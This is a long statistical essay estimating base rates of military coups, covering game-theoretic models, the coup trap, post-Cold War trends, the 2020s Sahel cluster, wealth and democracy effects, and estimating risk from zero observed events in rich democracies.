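The model treats every country-year as a separate two-stage game. In the first stage, potential participants learn the value of b, and a coup attempt takes place if and only if b is positive. The loss from failure, k, is set to 1. In the second stage, each person receives an imprecise signal of the regime's strength, θ, and joins if the signal is below a certain cutoff. The coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least θ, so a regime with a strength of zero or less falls even if nobody joins, and one with a strength above 1 survives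 even if everybody does.

Somebody whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between joining and staying out, so they must put the chance of success at 1 / (1 + b). When the signals are almost perfectly accurate, the coup succeeds if θ is no greater than b / (1 + b). The regime falls at any strength up to 0.5 if b is 1 and up to 0.75 if b is 3, because people will take on a stronger regime when they have more to gain.

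Baker and colleagues then let b and the average strength of a regime vary with country characteristics. Without these characteristics, the model reproduces the frequencies in the data: coup attempts in 7.8 percent of country-years and success in about 45 percent of those. (One passage in the paper gives 6.8 percent, but the estimated constant of −1.419 implies 7.8.) Adding characteristics reduces the sample from 10,764 to 5,076 country-years because of missing data. The smaller sample has 398 country-years with coup attempts, and coups succeeded in 173 of them.

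Higher income, faster growth, more democracy and a longer time since the last regime change are associated with a lower b, and so with fewer attempts. Protests are associated with a higher b. When Baker and colleagues simulated raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation, the number of coups fell by 7 percent, from 398 to about 370. The model explains regime strength much less well, partly because only coup-years contain information about it.

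Surprisingly, coup-proofing (arrangements that make it harder for the army to overthrow the government) is associated with weaker regimes. In a second simulation, more coup-proofing raised the number of successful coups by almost 16 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments already in danger adopt these measures, so the result is poor evidence that the measures backfire.

The same simulation left the number of attempts at exactly 398 because the model assumes that attempts depend only on b, so a stronger regime cannot deter anyone from trying. Real plotters presumably consider their chances of success. The model is therefore useful for separating the causes of attempts from the causes of success, but it cannot show how many more people would attempt a coup if coups became easier.

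Another weakness is that the data do not record how many people took part in each coup. Baker and colleagues needed this number to estimate how accurate people's private information is, so they assumed that fewer than 10 percent of potential participants joined a conspiratorial coup and more than 90 percent joined a popular one. Of the 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded. All 198 conspiratorial ones failed, but if these are the Cline Center's thwarted plots, they failed by definition and don't show how likely a small group that does act is to succeed. When Baker and colleagues moved the 10 and 90 percent cutoffs, their estimates of information quality changed, while their estimates for b and regime strength were fairly stable.

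### From one year to ten

People worried about AI-enabled coups usually want to know the risk over a decade or more. If the yearly chance of a coup is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one coup in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that every year passes without one. At 2.0 percent a year, the chance is about 18 percent over ten years and 45 percent over thirty.

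Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years gives 20 and 60 percent instead. This shortcut is accurate enough for small risks over short periods, but it badly overstates the chance over long ones. Over a decade, the choice of dataset still matters more than the error from this shortcut. With the Cline rate of 3.8 percent a year, the ten-year chance is 32 percent.

The formula assumes that p is the same in every year and country, but coups are far too concentrated for that to hold. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, which documents a copy of their data updated to 2015, gives 474 attempts in 96 countries, so roughly half the world's countries had none. In Zhu's count, eleven of the most coup-prone countries account for 154 of the 491 attempts (31 percent) but less than 7 percent of the country-years. Their attempt rate is nearly 19 percent a year, compared with 3 percent for other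 countries. Selecting countries because they had many coups exaggerates this gap somewhat, but chance could not produce one this large.

A hypothetical world of 100 countries shows how differences in risk affect the ten-year figure. Twenty countries have an 8 percent chance of a successful coup each year, and eighty have a 0.5 percent chance. The average is 2.0 percent, as in the Powell–Thyne data. Over ten years, the chance of at least one successful coup is 57 percent in each of the twenty risky countries and 5 percent in each of the others. The formula gives 18 percent for every country, which is much too low for the first group and nearly four times too high for the second. It is also slightly too high for a country picked at random, which has a 15 percent chance, because more of the coups are repeats in the same countries.

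### The coup trap

Coups can cluster because some countries have lasting weaknesses, such as poverty, or because a coup itself makes the next one more likely. Political scientists call the second pattern the coup trap, a term from Londregan and Poole's 1990 article *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, which covers 121 countries between 1950 and 1982.

A coup trap is hard to test for because poor countries have more coups, and coups might also make countries poorer. Londregan and Poole estimated the two relationships together and found that low income raises the risk of a coup, and that a past coup raises the risk of another even after accounting for income. They found little evidence that coups slow later economic growth, so slower growth is unlikely to be the main reason coups recur. A successful coup may instead show other officers that force works, or weaken the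 rules that would have given a new government some claim to obedience.

Later research mostly agrees that past coups predict new ones. One study tested 66 proposed causes across 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, using more than three million combinations of variables, and found that previous coups were among the most reliable predictors. However, at least one model that also accounts for regime type found no clear effect of the number of past coups.

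Prediction does not show which explanation is right. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio 2025), a short review of this research, describes a cycle in which weak economies and uncompetitive elections keep the risk high and each coup raises it further. But in data that pool many countries, risk would seem to fall with time since the last coup even if no country's risk ever changed, because the countries that go longest without a coup are mostly the ones that were safe all along. Baker and colleagues estimate that twenty more years since the last change of regime would lower the yearly chance of a coup event in a typical country from about 8 percent to 6 percent. Their data do not allow a separate baseline for each country, so some of this drop may reflect lasting differences between countries.

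If lasting weaknesses explain the clustering, a coup forty years ago is still informative for an estimate as long as those weaknesses remain. But if coups cause further coups, the recent past matters much more than the distant past.

To illustrate the trap's effect with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a successful coup is 10 percent in each of the five years after a coup and 1.3 percent in any other year. The long-run average is again about 2.0 percent a year. A country that has just had a coup has a 45 percent chance of another within ten years, compared with 12 percent for a country with no coup in the past five years. The formula would give 18 percent for both, because they have the same long-run average.

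Syria and Thailand each had 12 coup attempts in Zhu's count, of which 8 succeeded, or 10.7 successful coups per 100 years since 1950. At that rate, either country would have a 68 percent chance of at least one successful coup in the next ten years. But Syria's last successful coup brought Hafez al-Assad to power in 1970, and he and his son then ruled for more than fifty years, until rebels overthrew the son in 2024. A country with a constant yearly risk of 10.7 percent would have only a 0.4 percent chance of going fifty years without a successful coup. Thailand's army took power in 2006 and again in 2014. A risk estimate made in 2015 should therefore have been much higher for Thailand than for Syria, even though their averages were the same.

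## Correcting for the decline since the Cold War and the rise since 2020

The rate of about 2 successful coups per 100 country-years is an average over decades with very different rates. Plotters attempted about one coup a month worldwide in the 1960s, but only about two a year in the 2010s. A forecaster therefore has to decide which decades the coming ones are likely to resemble.

### Rates in three periods

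A natural place to split the data is the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a Wikipedia draft by SamuelRiv, copies the dated events from the 2020 edition of the Cline dataset. It lists 83 successful coups and 79 failed attempts from 1992 to 2019. The whole edition has 426 successes and 336 failures, which leaves 343 successes and 257 failures for 1945 to 1991.

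For 2020 to 2023, the table uses the increase in the Cline Center's totals between that edition and the one released in February 2024. All counts exclude conspiracies, and the country-years are rounded estimates.

| Period | Attempts | Successes | Country-years | Attempt rate | Successful-coup rate | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1991 | 600 | 343 | 6,000 | 10.0% | 5.7% | 57% |
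| 1992–2019 | 162 | 83 | 5,300 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 51% |
| 2020–2023 | 33 | 17 | 780 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 52% |

The copy is unofficial, and the last row may include a few older events that the center found later. The row stops at 2023 because the center then added more than a hundred events from other lists, so new coups can no longer be counted from growth in the totals.

The number of successful coups fell from 7.3 a year before 1992 to 3.0 a year afterwards, a drop of 59 percent. The rate per country-year fell further, by 73 percent, because the average number of independent states rose from about 128 to about 189. Most former colonies gained independence during the first period, and the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia added more states around the start of the second.

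The decline continued long after the Cold War. Of the 83 successful coups between 1992 and 2019, 43 happened before 2000, 23 in the 2000s and 17 in the 2010s. The successful-coup rate fell from about 2.9 percent in 1992–1999 to about 1.2 percent in the 2000s and 0.9 percent in the 2010s. Coup attempts fell similarly in the Powell–Thyne data, from an average of 12.3 a year in the 1960s to 2.2 a year in the 2010s, according to The Hindu.

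Whether coups have clearly increased since 2020 depends on the earlier period used for comparison. The average rate for 1992 to 2019 implies about 12 successful coups in 780 country-years, and chance alone would produce 17 or more about 11 percent of the time. The rate for the 2010s implies about 7, and chance would then produce 17 or more less than once in a thousand times. These calculations treat coups as independent events, so they overstate how surprising a cluster is.

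### Why coups became rarer

Africa has had more coup attempts than any other region, and VOA's *By The Numbers* gives the Powell–Thyne counts for the continent by decade.

| Decade | Attempts in Africa | Successes | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960s | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970s | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 1980s | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| 1990s | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2000s | 22 | 8 | 36% |
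| 2010s | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| 2020 to early October 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

This table also suggests that one of the RAND forecasts described earlier mistakenly used Africa's coup rate for a question about the whole world. The user's rate of 1.65 successful coups a year matches the African total since 1960 (106 coups in 64 years), and the global rate is roughly twice as high.

One common explanation for the decline is that the superpowers stopped sponsoring coups. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union helped to overthrow governments they disliked and accepted new rulers who took their side. Powell told VOA that there was "effectively an unwritten rule" that whoever controlled the capital was legitimate. Latin America fits this explanation well, since The Hindu's figures show about four coup attempts a year there in the 1950s and none in the 2010s.

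The drop in foreign sponsorship after the Cold War explains less in Africa, which had 39 coup attempts in the 1980s and another 39 in the 1990s. Foreign patrons had also protected friendly rulers there, so the end of the Cold War may have made some coups more likely and others less likely. Some sponsorship also continued. Powell and Thyne mention American efforts against Saddam Hussein in 1991 and Hugo Chávez in 2002. The Cline data cannot settle how much the drop in sponsorship mattered, because they record whether a foreign government was involved in a coup but not which one.

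A second explanation is that regional organisations began to punish coups, which fits the timing in Africa, where attempts fell sharply only in the 2000s. In 2000 African governments agreed that their continental body, now the African Union, would suspend any government that took power unconstitutionally. Powell thinks plotters responded by waiting until conditions at home were terrible or they believed they could survive the sanctions.

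Enforcement has been uneven, however. The West African bloc ECOWAS reversed a 1997 coup in Sierra Leone after nine months, but it already had a large peacekeeping force in the country. When soldiers took power in Niger in 2023, ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, but the junta stayed in power. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, left the bloc in January 2025. African economies also grew faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so the timing alone does not show that the rules caused the decline.

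Rising incomes and the spread of elections have better statistical support as explanations, since Baker and colleagues link both income and democracy to fewer coup events. But these two factors do not explain the whole decline. With both held constant, the model's time trend would still lower a typical country's yearly chance of a coup event from 8 percent to about 3.5 percent over thirty years.

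Elections can also prompt coups. Soldiers in Gabon seized power in August 2023, after an election that would have extended the Bongo family's rule of more than five decades. Nigeria is a better example of elections bringing stability. It had eight coup attempts after independence, six of them successful, but has changed governments through elections since 1999.

Rulers may also have become better at protecting themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. Baker and colleagues' average score for coup-proofing is nearly the same in years without a coup event (1.75), with a failed one (1.67) and with a successful one (1.72).

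Measures that stop one group of soldiers from staging a coup can also empower another group. In research cited by The Hindu, Holger Albrecht and Ferdinand Eibl suggest that military spending may discourage senior officers from staging coups, while social spending may discourage combat officers. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tiani led the presidential guard for twelve years before overthrowing the president in 2023. The guard protected him from other soldiers in 2026.

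For a forecast, these explanations differ mainly in how easily each cause could reverse. Countries rarely lose decades of economic growth, but foreign governments can start tolerating coups again within a few years. Their tolerance is hard to measure, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained decline in coups came from a fall in tolerance.

### The rise since 2020

The Hindu counts 14 attempts in the Powell–Thyne data from January 2020 to July 2023, nine of which succeeded. Soldiers took power twice in Mali, twice in Burkina Faso, and once each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Myanmar. A coup in Gabon in August 2023 brought the number of successes to ten.

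After that, successful coups became rare again. In October 2023, VOA reported a total of 245 successful coups since 1950, and Zhu gives the same total up to 2024. The next two successes came in late 2025. In October, an army unit took power in Madagascar after weeks of protests. On 26 November, soldiers seized power in Guinea-Bissau, three days after a general election and before officials had announced the results.

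The Guinea-Bissau junta has held power well beyond the seven days required by Powell and Thyne's test. Its leader had promised elections within a year (allAfrica, *Guinée Bissau*, 2026), but on the anniversary of the coup, the junta postponed them until November 2028 (Associated Press, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026).

The Cline Center appears to have mislabelled this coup as a conspiracy when it released a new version of its data on 10 February 2026. It removed the label a week later. The event's number, 40411262025, combines what appears to be the country code for Guinea-Bissau with the date of the coup. Anyone who filtered out conspiracies during that week would have excluded a successful coup. Some opponents suspected that the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, had staged the coup himself, which he denied. If evidence confirmed their suspicion,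 the case would no longer fit Powell and Thyne's definition.

Other recent events failed at different stages. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed the president, but loyal forces defeated them the same day. This should count as a failed attempt in both datasets. allAfrica's *Mali* describes two other cases. In August 2025 Mali's junta arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after a reported coup attempt, and in January 2026 a plot came to light in Burkina Faso. The Burkina Faso plot would count as a conspiracy in the Cline data, and so would the Mali case if the arrests came before anyone acted. Powell and Thyne would leave out either case unless it involved an overt attempt.

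On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked several sites in the capital, Niamey, and took control of an air base. State media described them as "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). State television went off air for just over an hour. A diplomatic source told AFP that the presidential guard retook the base with Russian help.

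News reports called the event in Niamey both a mutiny and a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne distinguish the two by whether the soldiers threatened the chief executive. Nepalese police who revolted over food rations, for example, did not. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites a security source who told AFP that the soldiers in Niamey had tried to enter the presidential palace, which supports Powell and Thyne's tentative decision to record a coup attempt. The attempt failed because the junta regained control within about a day. No later attempt seems to have been reported anywhere by late November 2026.

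### A lasting change or a regional cluster

Most of the recent successful coups were in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Five countries there (Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad and Sudan) had seven of the world's twelve between January 2020 and November 2026, or about 20 per 100 country-years. The rest of the world had five, or about 0.4 per 100 country-years.

In the 2010s, the rest of the world had at least five successful coups: two in Egypt and one each in Guinea-Bissau, Zimbabwe and Thailand. That is about 0.3 per 100 country-years, so the risk outside the Sahel has hardly changed. Picking out five countries because they had coups exaggerates the difference between them and the rest of the world, but not enough to explain it.

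Coup researchers mostly describe a regional problem that could persist. Powell told VOA in 2023 that most African countries no longer regarded coups as a threat, while the Sahel still had many of the usual causes, including poverty and insurgency. He said he would be surprised if coups continued at the rate of 2020 to 2023, but he was certain they would remain more common than people had been used to. So far he seems to have been right on both points. Two coups succeeded in the three years after Gabon's, far fewer than the ten before, but there were also failed attempts in Benin and Niger in 2025 and 2026.

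Coup risk in the Sahel may sustain itself, according to the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), he argues that juntas take power promising to defeat jihadist insurgents and then fail to do so. Junior officers bear the losses but have little say in how the army fights, and some turn against the junta. The rebels in Niamey included soldiers from the south-west, where Islamic State fighters have inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses.

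The argument fits the repeated coups in Mali and Burkina Faso, but it depends on an insurgency and a discontented army. Most of the countries where people worry about AI-enabled coups have neither, so coups in the Sahel are not a reason to raise the estimate for Canada, for example.

Other explanations for the rise were global. In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres blamed divisions between the great powers, the effects of COVID-19, and the Security Council's failure to respond strongly. The pandemic cannot fully explain the rise, because soldiers in Niger and Gabon took power after its worst phase. The divisions between the great powers have lasted longer. Russia and China blocked new UN sanctions against Mali's junta, and Russian forces helped keep Niger's junta in power. If great powers again protect friendly military rulers, one suspected cause of the decline in coups since the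 Cold War will have weakened.

### Are coups succeeding more often?

Several sources have claimed that coup attempts are becoming more likely to succeed. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* made this claim in 2016. VOA also concluded that coups were becoming more effective, because nine of the 14 African attempts since 2020 had succeeded. Powell and Thyne had noticed a similar rise in 2011, when they found that 12 of the 18 attempts worldwide since 2003 had succeeded. If the success rate has risen, a prior based on the fall in attempts would overstate the fall in successful coups.

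But 18 attempts are too few to establish a trend. If each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about 12 percent of the time, and at least nine of 14 about 21 percent of the time. With 12 successes in 18 attempts, the 95 percent range for the true success rate is about 44 to 84 percent.

Starting in 2003 also makes the rise look larger. According to Powell and Thyne, the success share peaked around 1970 and 1980 and then declined until the turn of the century, so they started counting just as it recovered. The next few years looked ordinary. The total in *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, which runs to September 2015, is 17 attempts and nine successes higher than the total for 2010. The success share for those additional attempts is 53 percent, although revisions to older events may account for part of the difference.

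Baker and colleagues describe the share of coup attempts that succeeded as "comparatively stable" over 1950 to 2021. They count conspiracies as failures, so their measured share would fall if researchers became better at finding thwarted plots. Excluding conspiracies, the success rate in the Cline data was 58 percent for 1992 to 1999, 44 percent for the 2000s, 47 percent for the 2010s and 52 percent for 2020 to 2023. Each period includes between 33 and 74 attempts, and the rate does not rise steadily. It is therefore still reasonable to assume a constant success rate of about half for conventional coups.

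### Choosing a time window

The table below gives the prior for an average country over three time windows, using the same Cline counts as before. The last column converts each rate to the Powell–Thyne definition by reducing Powell and Thyne's all-years rate of 2.0 percent by the same proportion as the Cline rate falls.

| Window | Attempts | Successes | Country-years | Successful-coup rate | Chance in ten years | Powell–Thyne equivalent |
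|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–2023 | 795 | 443 | 12,080 | 3.7% | 31% | 2.0% |
| 1992–2023 | 195 | 100 | 6,080 | 1.6% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 50 | 25 | 1,940 | 1.3% | 12% | 0.7% |

The conversion assumes that coups became rarer at the same pace under both definitions. A direct count supports the conversion for the shortest window. In the ten years to late November 2026, 14 successful coups fit Powell and Thyne's definition: the 12 since 2020 and those in Zimbabwe in 2017 and Sudan in 2019. Dividing by about 1,950 country-years gives 0.7 percent per country per year.

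The full dataset has the most cases, but over three quarters of its successful coups happened before 1992. Using all years assumes that the next decade is as likely to resemble the 1960s as the 2010s. This is hard to defend for an ordinary forecast, because many of the countries that had coups in the 1960s were newly independent.

Starting in 1992 assumes that the end of the Cold War was a lasting change and that the years since then are similar enough to average. Those years are not very similar, since the rate in the 1990s was about three times the rate in the 2010s. However, the window includes both a period of upheaval and a calm one, and with 100 successful coups, the uncertainty from chance is fairly small, about 20 percent either way.

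A ten-year window assumes that recent conditions, including the wars in the Sahel, will continue. It contains only 25 successful coups, so chance alone could move the rate by about 40 percent in either direction. The rate also depends on the window's exact dates, because ten successful coups in the Powell–Thyne data fell between August 2020 and August 2023.

For most purposes, the window from 1992 is the best starting point, with the ten-year rate as a lower alternative. A forecaster who expects great powers to sponsor coups again can raise the estimate by giving some weight to the Cold War rate. That rate is 5.7 percent in the Cline data, which corresponds to about 3.1 percent under the Powell–Thyne definition. Giving a 20 percent chance to a return of Cold War conditions and an 80 percent chance to recent conditions produces a prior of about 1.2 percent (0.2 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 0.7).

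The choice of years matters even more for self-coups. SamuelRiv's copy labels only eight events from 1992 to 2019 as auto-coups, five of them successful, and none is later than 2005. Five successes in 5,300 country-years is a rate of about 0.09 percent, roughly a third of the Cline rate of 0.25 percent for all years. This doesn't necessarily mean that leaders stopped seizing power, because a list of dated events misses gradual takeovers such as Venezuela's.

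## Correcting for wealth and type of government

The rate of 0.7 to 0.9 percent a year is an average, and few countries are close to it. The risk is several times higher in poor countries with young governments, while old, rich democracies have had no recorded successful coups since the Second World War. A forecaster estimating the risk for the United States or China therefore needs a narrower reference class, but a class that is too narrow may contain no coups.

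### Where coups happen

Powell and Thyne broke down the 457 attempts in their first release by region. The successes below follow from the success shares they give.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share of all attempts | Successes | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 37% | 87 | 51% |
| Americas | 145 | 32% | 70 | 48% |
| Middle East | 72 | 16% | 33 | 46% |
| Asia | 59 | 13% | 33 | 56% |
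| Europe | 12 | 3% | 4 | 33% |

Africa had roughly 2,400 country-years in this period and Europe roughly 2,000, so the successful-coup rate was about 3.6 percent a year in Africa and 0.2 percent in Europe. Almost all of that gap comes from how often coups were attempted. Four of Europe's 12 attempts succeeded, a low share that could be chance, since four or fewer would succeed about 19 percent of the time if each attempt had even odds. Even the European rate is too high for a country like Sweden. Coups in Greece in 1967 and 1973, and in Portugal and Cyprus in 1974, would account for all four successes, and none of these countries was then a rich, long-standing democracy.

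The type of government matters too. About a quarter of successful coups since 1950 overthrew elected governments. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) covered 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, and democracies made up about 40 percent of its country-years. If that share is roughly right for the whole period since 1950, autocracies had about twice as many successful coups per country-year as democracies. The gap between Africa and Europe is much larger, so knowing only that a country holds elections should not lower the estimate very much.

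The Cline data show a similar pattern for income. In the country-years that Baker and colleagues studied, typical income per head was about $5,400 in years without a coup event and about $3,100 in years with one. Income was almost the same whether the coup failed or succeeded. The economy grew by 1.9 percent on average in years without a coup event and shrank by 2.1 percent in years with a successful coup, although a coup can itself cause a slump.

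### Does wealth itself protect a government?

Londregan and Poole found a link between poverty and coups. The Globalist, apparently describing their study, reports that each doubling of income per head cuts the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region.

The two ends of that range imply very different risks at higher incomes, because the effect compounds with each doubling. Suppose a country with an income of $1,000 has a 5 percent chance of a successful coup each year. An income of $16,000 is four doublings higher. If each doubling cuts the risk by 40 percent, the risk falls to about 0.65 percent (5 × 0.6⁴). If each cuts it by 70 percent, the risk falls to about 0.04 percent (5 × 0.3⁴), one-sixteenth as high.

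Przeworski and Limongi measured how often democracies at each income level turned into dictatorships, counting every kind of breakdown, including self-coups. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, and tripling them makes them roughly comparable to incomes today. The last column gives predictions from a statistical model they fitted to the same data, using only income and its square.

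| Income per head | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Yearly rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 0.06% |

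The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income was just over $6,000 the year before the army removed President Isabel Perón in 1976. The zero in the last row is unlikely to be luck. Between $5,000 and $7,000, two democracies fell in 234 years. At that rate, about five should have fallen in the 619 years above $7,000, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 200.

Newer tests find that income has a weaker effect. In Baker and colleagues' model, doubling a typical country's income lowers the yearly chance of a coup event by only about a fifth, from about 8 percent to 6.3 percent. Part of the difference is that their model also includes economic growth, democracy and the age of the regime, which all tend to be higher in rich countries. They also count failed coups and thwarted plots. When they added controls for region, the estimated effect shrank by about a third, so some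 of it reflects other differences between regions. They found no measurable effect of income or democracy on whether an attempt succeeds, which is a reason to adjust the attempt rate for wealth but leave the share of attempts that succeed at about half.

In *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000) looked only at autocracies and found that income level had little effect on the probability of a coup attempt. A recession raised that probability the following year by 47 percent on average. Their result is a reason against using wealth to lower the estimate for a rich autocracy, since most of the evidence that wealth protects governments comes from comparisons that include democracies.

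Researchers also dispute whether income causes any of this. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004) compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as colonial history. The link between income and democracy then disappeared. They also looked at changes in income that came from outside a country's politics and found that these had no effect on democracy. Norway, for example, may be both rich and democratic because of institutions that developed long before 1950. The study measures democracy, not coups, but the same argument could apply to coups.

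Coups could also cause poverty. Londregan and Poole found little sign of this. But PoliSciData's summary of *Uncertain Times*, a newer study by Kevin Grier, Robin Grier and Henry Moncrieff, reports that a successful coup lowers income per head by 10 to 12 percent within five years, mainly through less investment, weaker rule of law and more repression. That drop is too small to explain why coup rates in poor and rich democracies differ by a factor of ten or more. If each doubling of income cuts the risk by 40 to 70 percent, an income 10 to 12 percent lower corresponds to a risk only 8 to 25 percent higher.

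A forecaster can use income as a predictor without settling whether wealth itself prevents coups. If rich democracies rarely have coups, then a rich democracy probably has a low risk. The cause matters when forecasting how a change in wealth would affect risk. A sudden boom should lower a country's risk if wealth protects governments, but it may do nothing if old institutions explain both wealth and stability.

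### Forecasts for individual countries

Statistical models can combine many predictors to estimate each country's risk. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts changes of leader that break a country's rules or conventions. It uses monthly data on up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014, which include 45 such changes. Coups made up about a third of the cases in which a leader lost power this way, and mass protests made up slightly more.

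Their method separates countries that are at risk from countries that are practically immune, such as Canada and Japan. For each month, it estimates the probability that a country is at risk and the probability of a leadership change if the country is at risk, then multiplies the two to get a forecast. If a country has a 50 percent chance of being at risk, and at-risk countries like it have a 2 percent monthly chance of a change, its forecast is 1 percent. Slow-moving conditions such as income mostly determine the probability of being at risk, while protests, conflict and inflation help to predict the timing. Beger and colleagues built seven of these models, each based on a different explanation, and averaged them. The two models based on unrest spreading from neighbouring countries and on internal conflict received 97 percent of the weight.

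The models were tested on data from May 2012 to March 2014 that had not been used to build them. These data included eight country-months (one country in one month) with an irregular change of leader and 3,764 without one. Given a random country-month with a change and another without, the combined model assigned a higher risk to the first 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It classified 99.2 percent of country-months correctly, but this figure is meaningless because a forecast that no leader would ever fall would have been right 99.8 percent of the time. The model predicted about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of one.

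In May 2014 Beger and colleagues published probabilities for April to September of that year. Ukraine had the highest, at 28 percent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19 percent and Yemen at 10 percent. Thailand was fifth at 6 percent, and its army took power two weeks after they delivered the forecast. The probabilities for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, which is close to the one change that occurred among them. One case is not enough to show that the probabilities were accurate. Burkina Faso was not in the top 20, and mass protests forced out its president a month after the forecast period ended.

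These forecasts can't be used as a coup rate for Europe, because the data behind them include prime ministers who left office under pressure from protests, as in Romania in 2012. Greece's forecast was a 3 percent chance of an irregular change over six months, or about 6 percent a year, but that is not its chance of a coup. CoupCast, started by the research organisation One Earth Future, was more relevant because it published monthly probabilities of coup attempts alone.

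All such models have trouble with countries that have never had a coup. Beger and colleagues classed a period as at risk if it ended in an irregular change and as not at risk if no such change had yet happened. They acknowledge that this could misclassify a country whose leader falls later. Canada's low probability therefore mostly reflects its having had no such event.

Baker and colleagues' model has the same problem, although it has no separate group of immune countries. Calculated from their published estimates, the yearly chance of a coup event in a full democracy with an income of $50,000 in 2021 is about 0.5 percent if the regime is 50 years old, 0.2 percent if it is 100 years old, and 0.02 percent if it is 200 years old. The average regime in their data is 16 years old, so the answer for the United States depends almost entirely on extending a curve fitted to much younger regimes.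 The 25-fold difference between the first and last figures comes from the shape of that curve.

### Attempts in rich democracies

The alternative is to count events in rich, long-standing democracies. The table below lists the best-known coup attempts and near misses since 1950 in countries with elected governments and incomes of about $6,000 or more per person in 1985 dollars. It also shows which cases meet a stricter test of income above $7,000 and at least twenty unbroken years of democracy. The incomes are approximate.

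| Case | Above $7,000? | Twenty years of democracy? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, April 1961 | No | No | Failed within days |
| Italy, December 1970 | Yes | Yes | Plotters called it off |
| Argentina, March 1976 | No | No | Succeeded |
| Spain, February 1981 | Yes | No | Failed within a day |
| Trinidad and Tobago, July 1990 | Yes | Yes | Outsiders failed within a week |
| Venezuela, February and November 1992 | Close | Yes | Failed |
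| Thailand, September 2006 | No | No | Succeeded |
| Thailand, May 2014 | Close | No | Succeeded |
| Turkey, July 2016 | Yes | Disputed | Failed within a day |

Four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Many conscripts refused to follow them after de Gaulle appealed to the country on television and radio. In Spain, about 200 Civil Guards stormed parliament and held its members overnight, while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to stand down. Both democracies were young, and both outcomes depended on which orders soldiers would obey.

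The Italian case comes closest to a military coup in an old, rich democracy. Junio Valerio Borghese, a former fascist naval commander, gathered armed men in Rome but called off the operation the same night. Powell and Thyne's rules would probably classify it as a plot and exclude it. They would also exclude the attack in Trinidad and Tobago, where an Islamist group took the prime minister hostage, because the attackers came from outside the state.

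The table leaves out self-coups, such as the South Korean president's declaration of martial law in 2024, and the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, which the Cline Center labels an attempted auto-coup. Both countries pass the stricter test, so estimates for the ruler scenario should include these two failed attempts.

None of the cases that clearly pass the stricter test was a successful coup, so the yearly rate has to be estimated from a count of zero.

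### Estimating a rate from zero events

Suppose there have been no successful coups in 2,000 country-years, which is close to the total for all democracies with incomes above $7,000. Przeworski and Limongi's data contain 619 such years up to 1990, and an average of nearly forty countries a year since then would add almost 1,400 more. Three simple rules give an estimate of the rate when there have been no successes.

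The rule of three gives an upper bound on the yearly chance of a coup when the record contains none. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of no coup in n country-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 2,000 country-years, the bound is 0.15 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no coups would be less than 5 percent. The bound is not a best estimate, and the true rate could be far below it.

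Laplace's rule estimates the yearly risk of a successful coup by first treating every value between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, then updating on the record. After s successful coups in n country-years, the mean of the updated distribution is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no successful coups in 2,000 country-years, this is 1 / 2,002, or about 0.05 percent. The starting assumption is implausible for coups, since nobody thinks a 60 percent yearly risk in Denmark was ever as likely as a 1 percent risk.

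The Jeffreys prior puts more of the starting probability near 0 and 100 percent. The statistician Harold Jeffreys derived it by requiring that the answer be the same whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. The estimate becomes (s + 0.5) / (n + 1), or about 0.025 percent. This is half of Laplace's estimate because the rule in effect adds half a coup to the record instead of a whole one.

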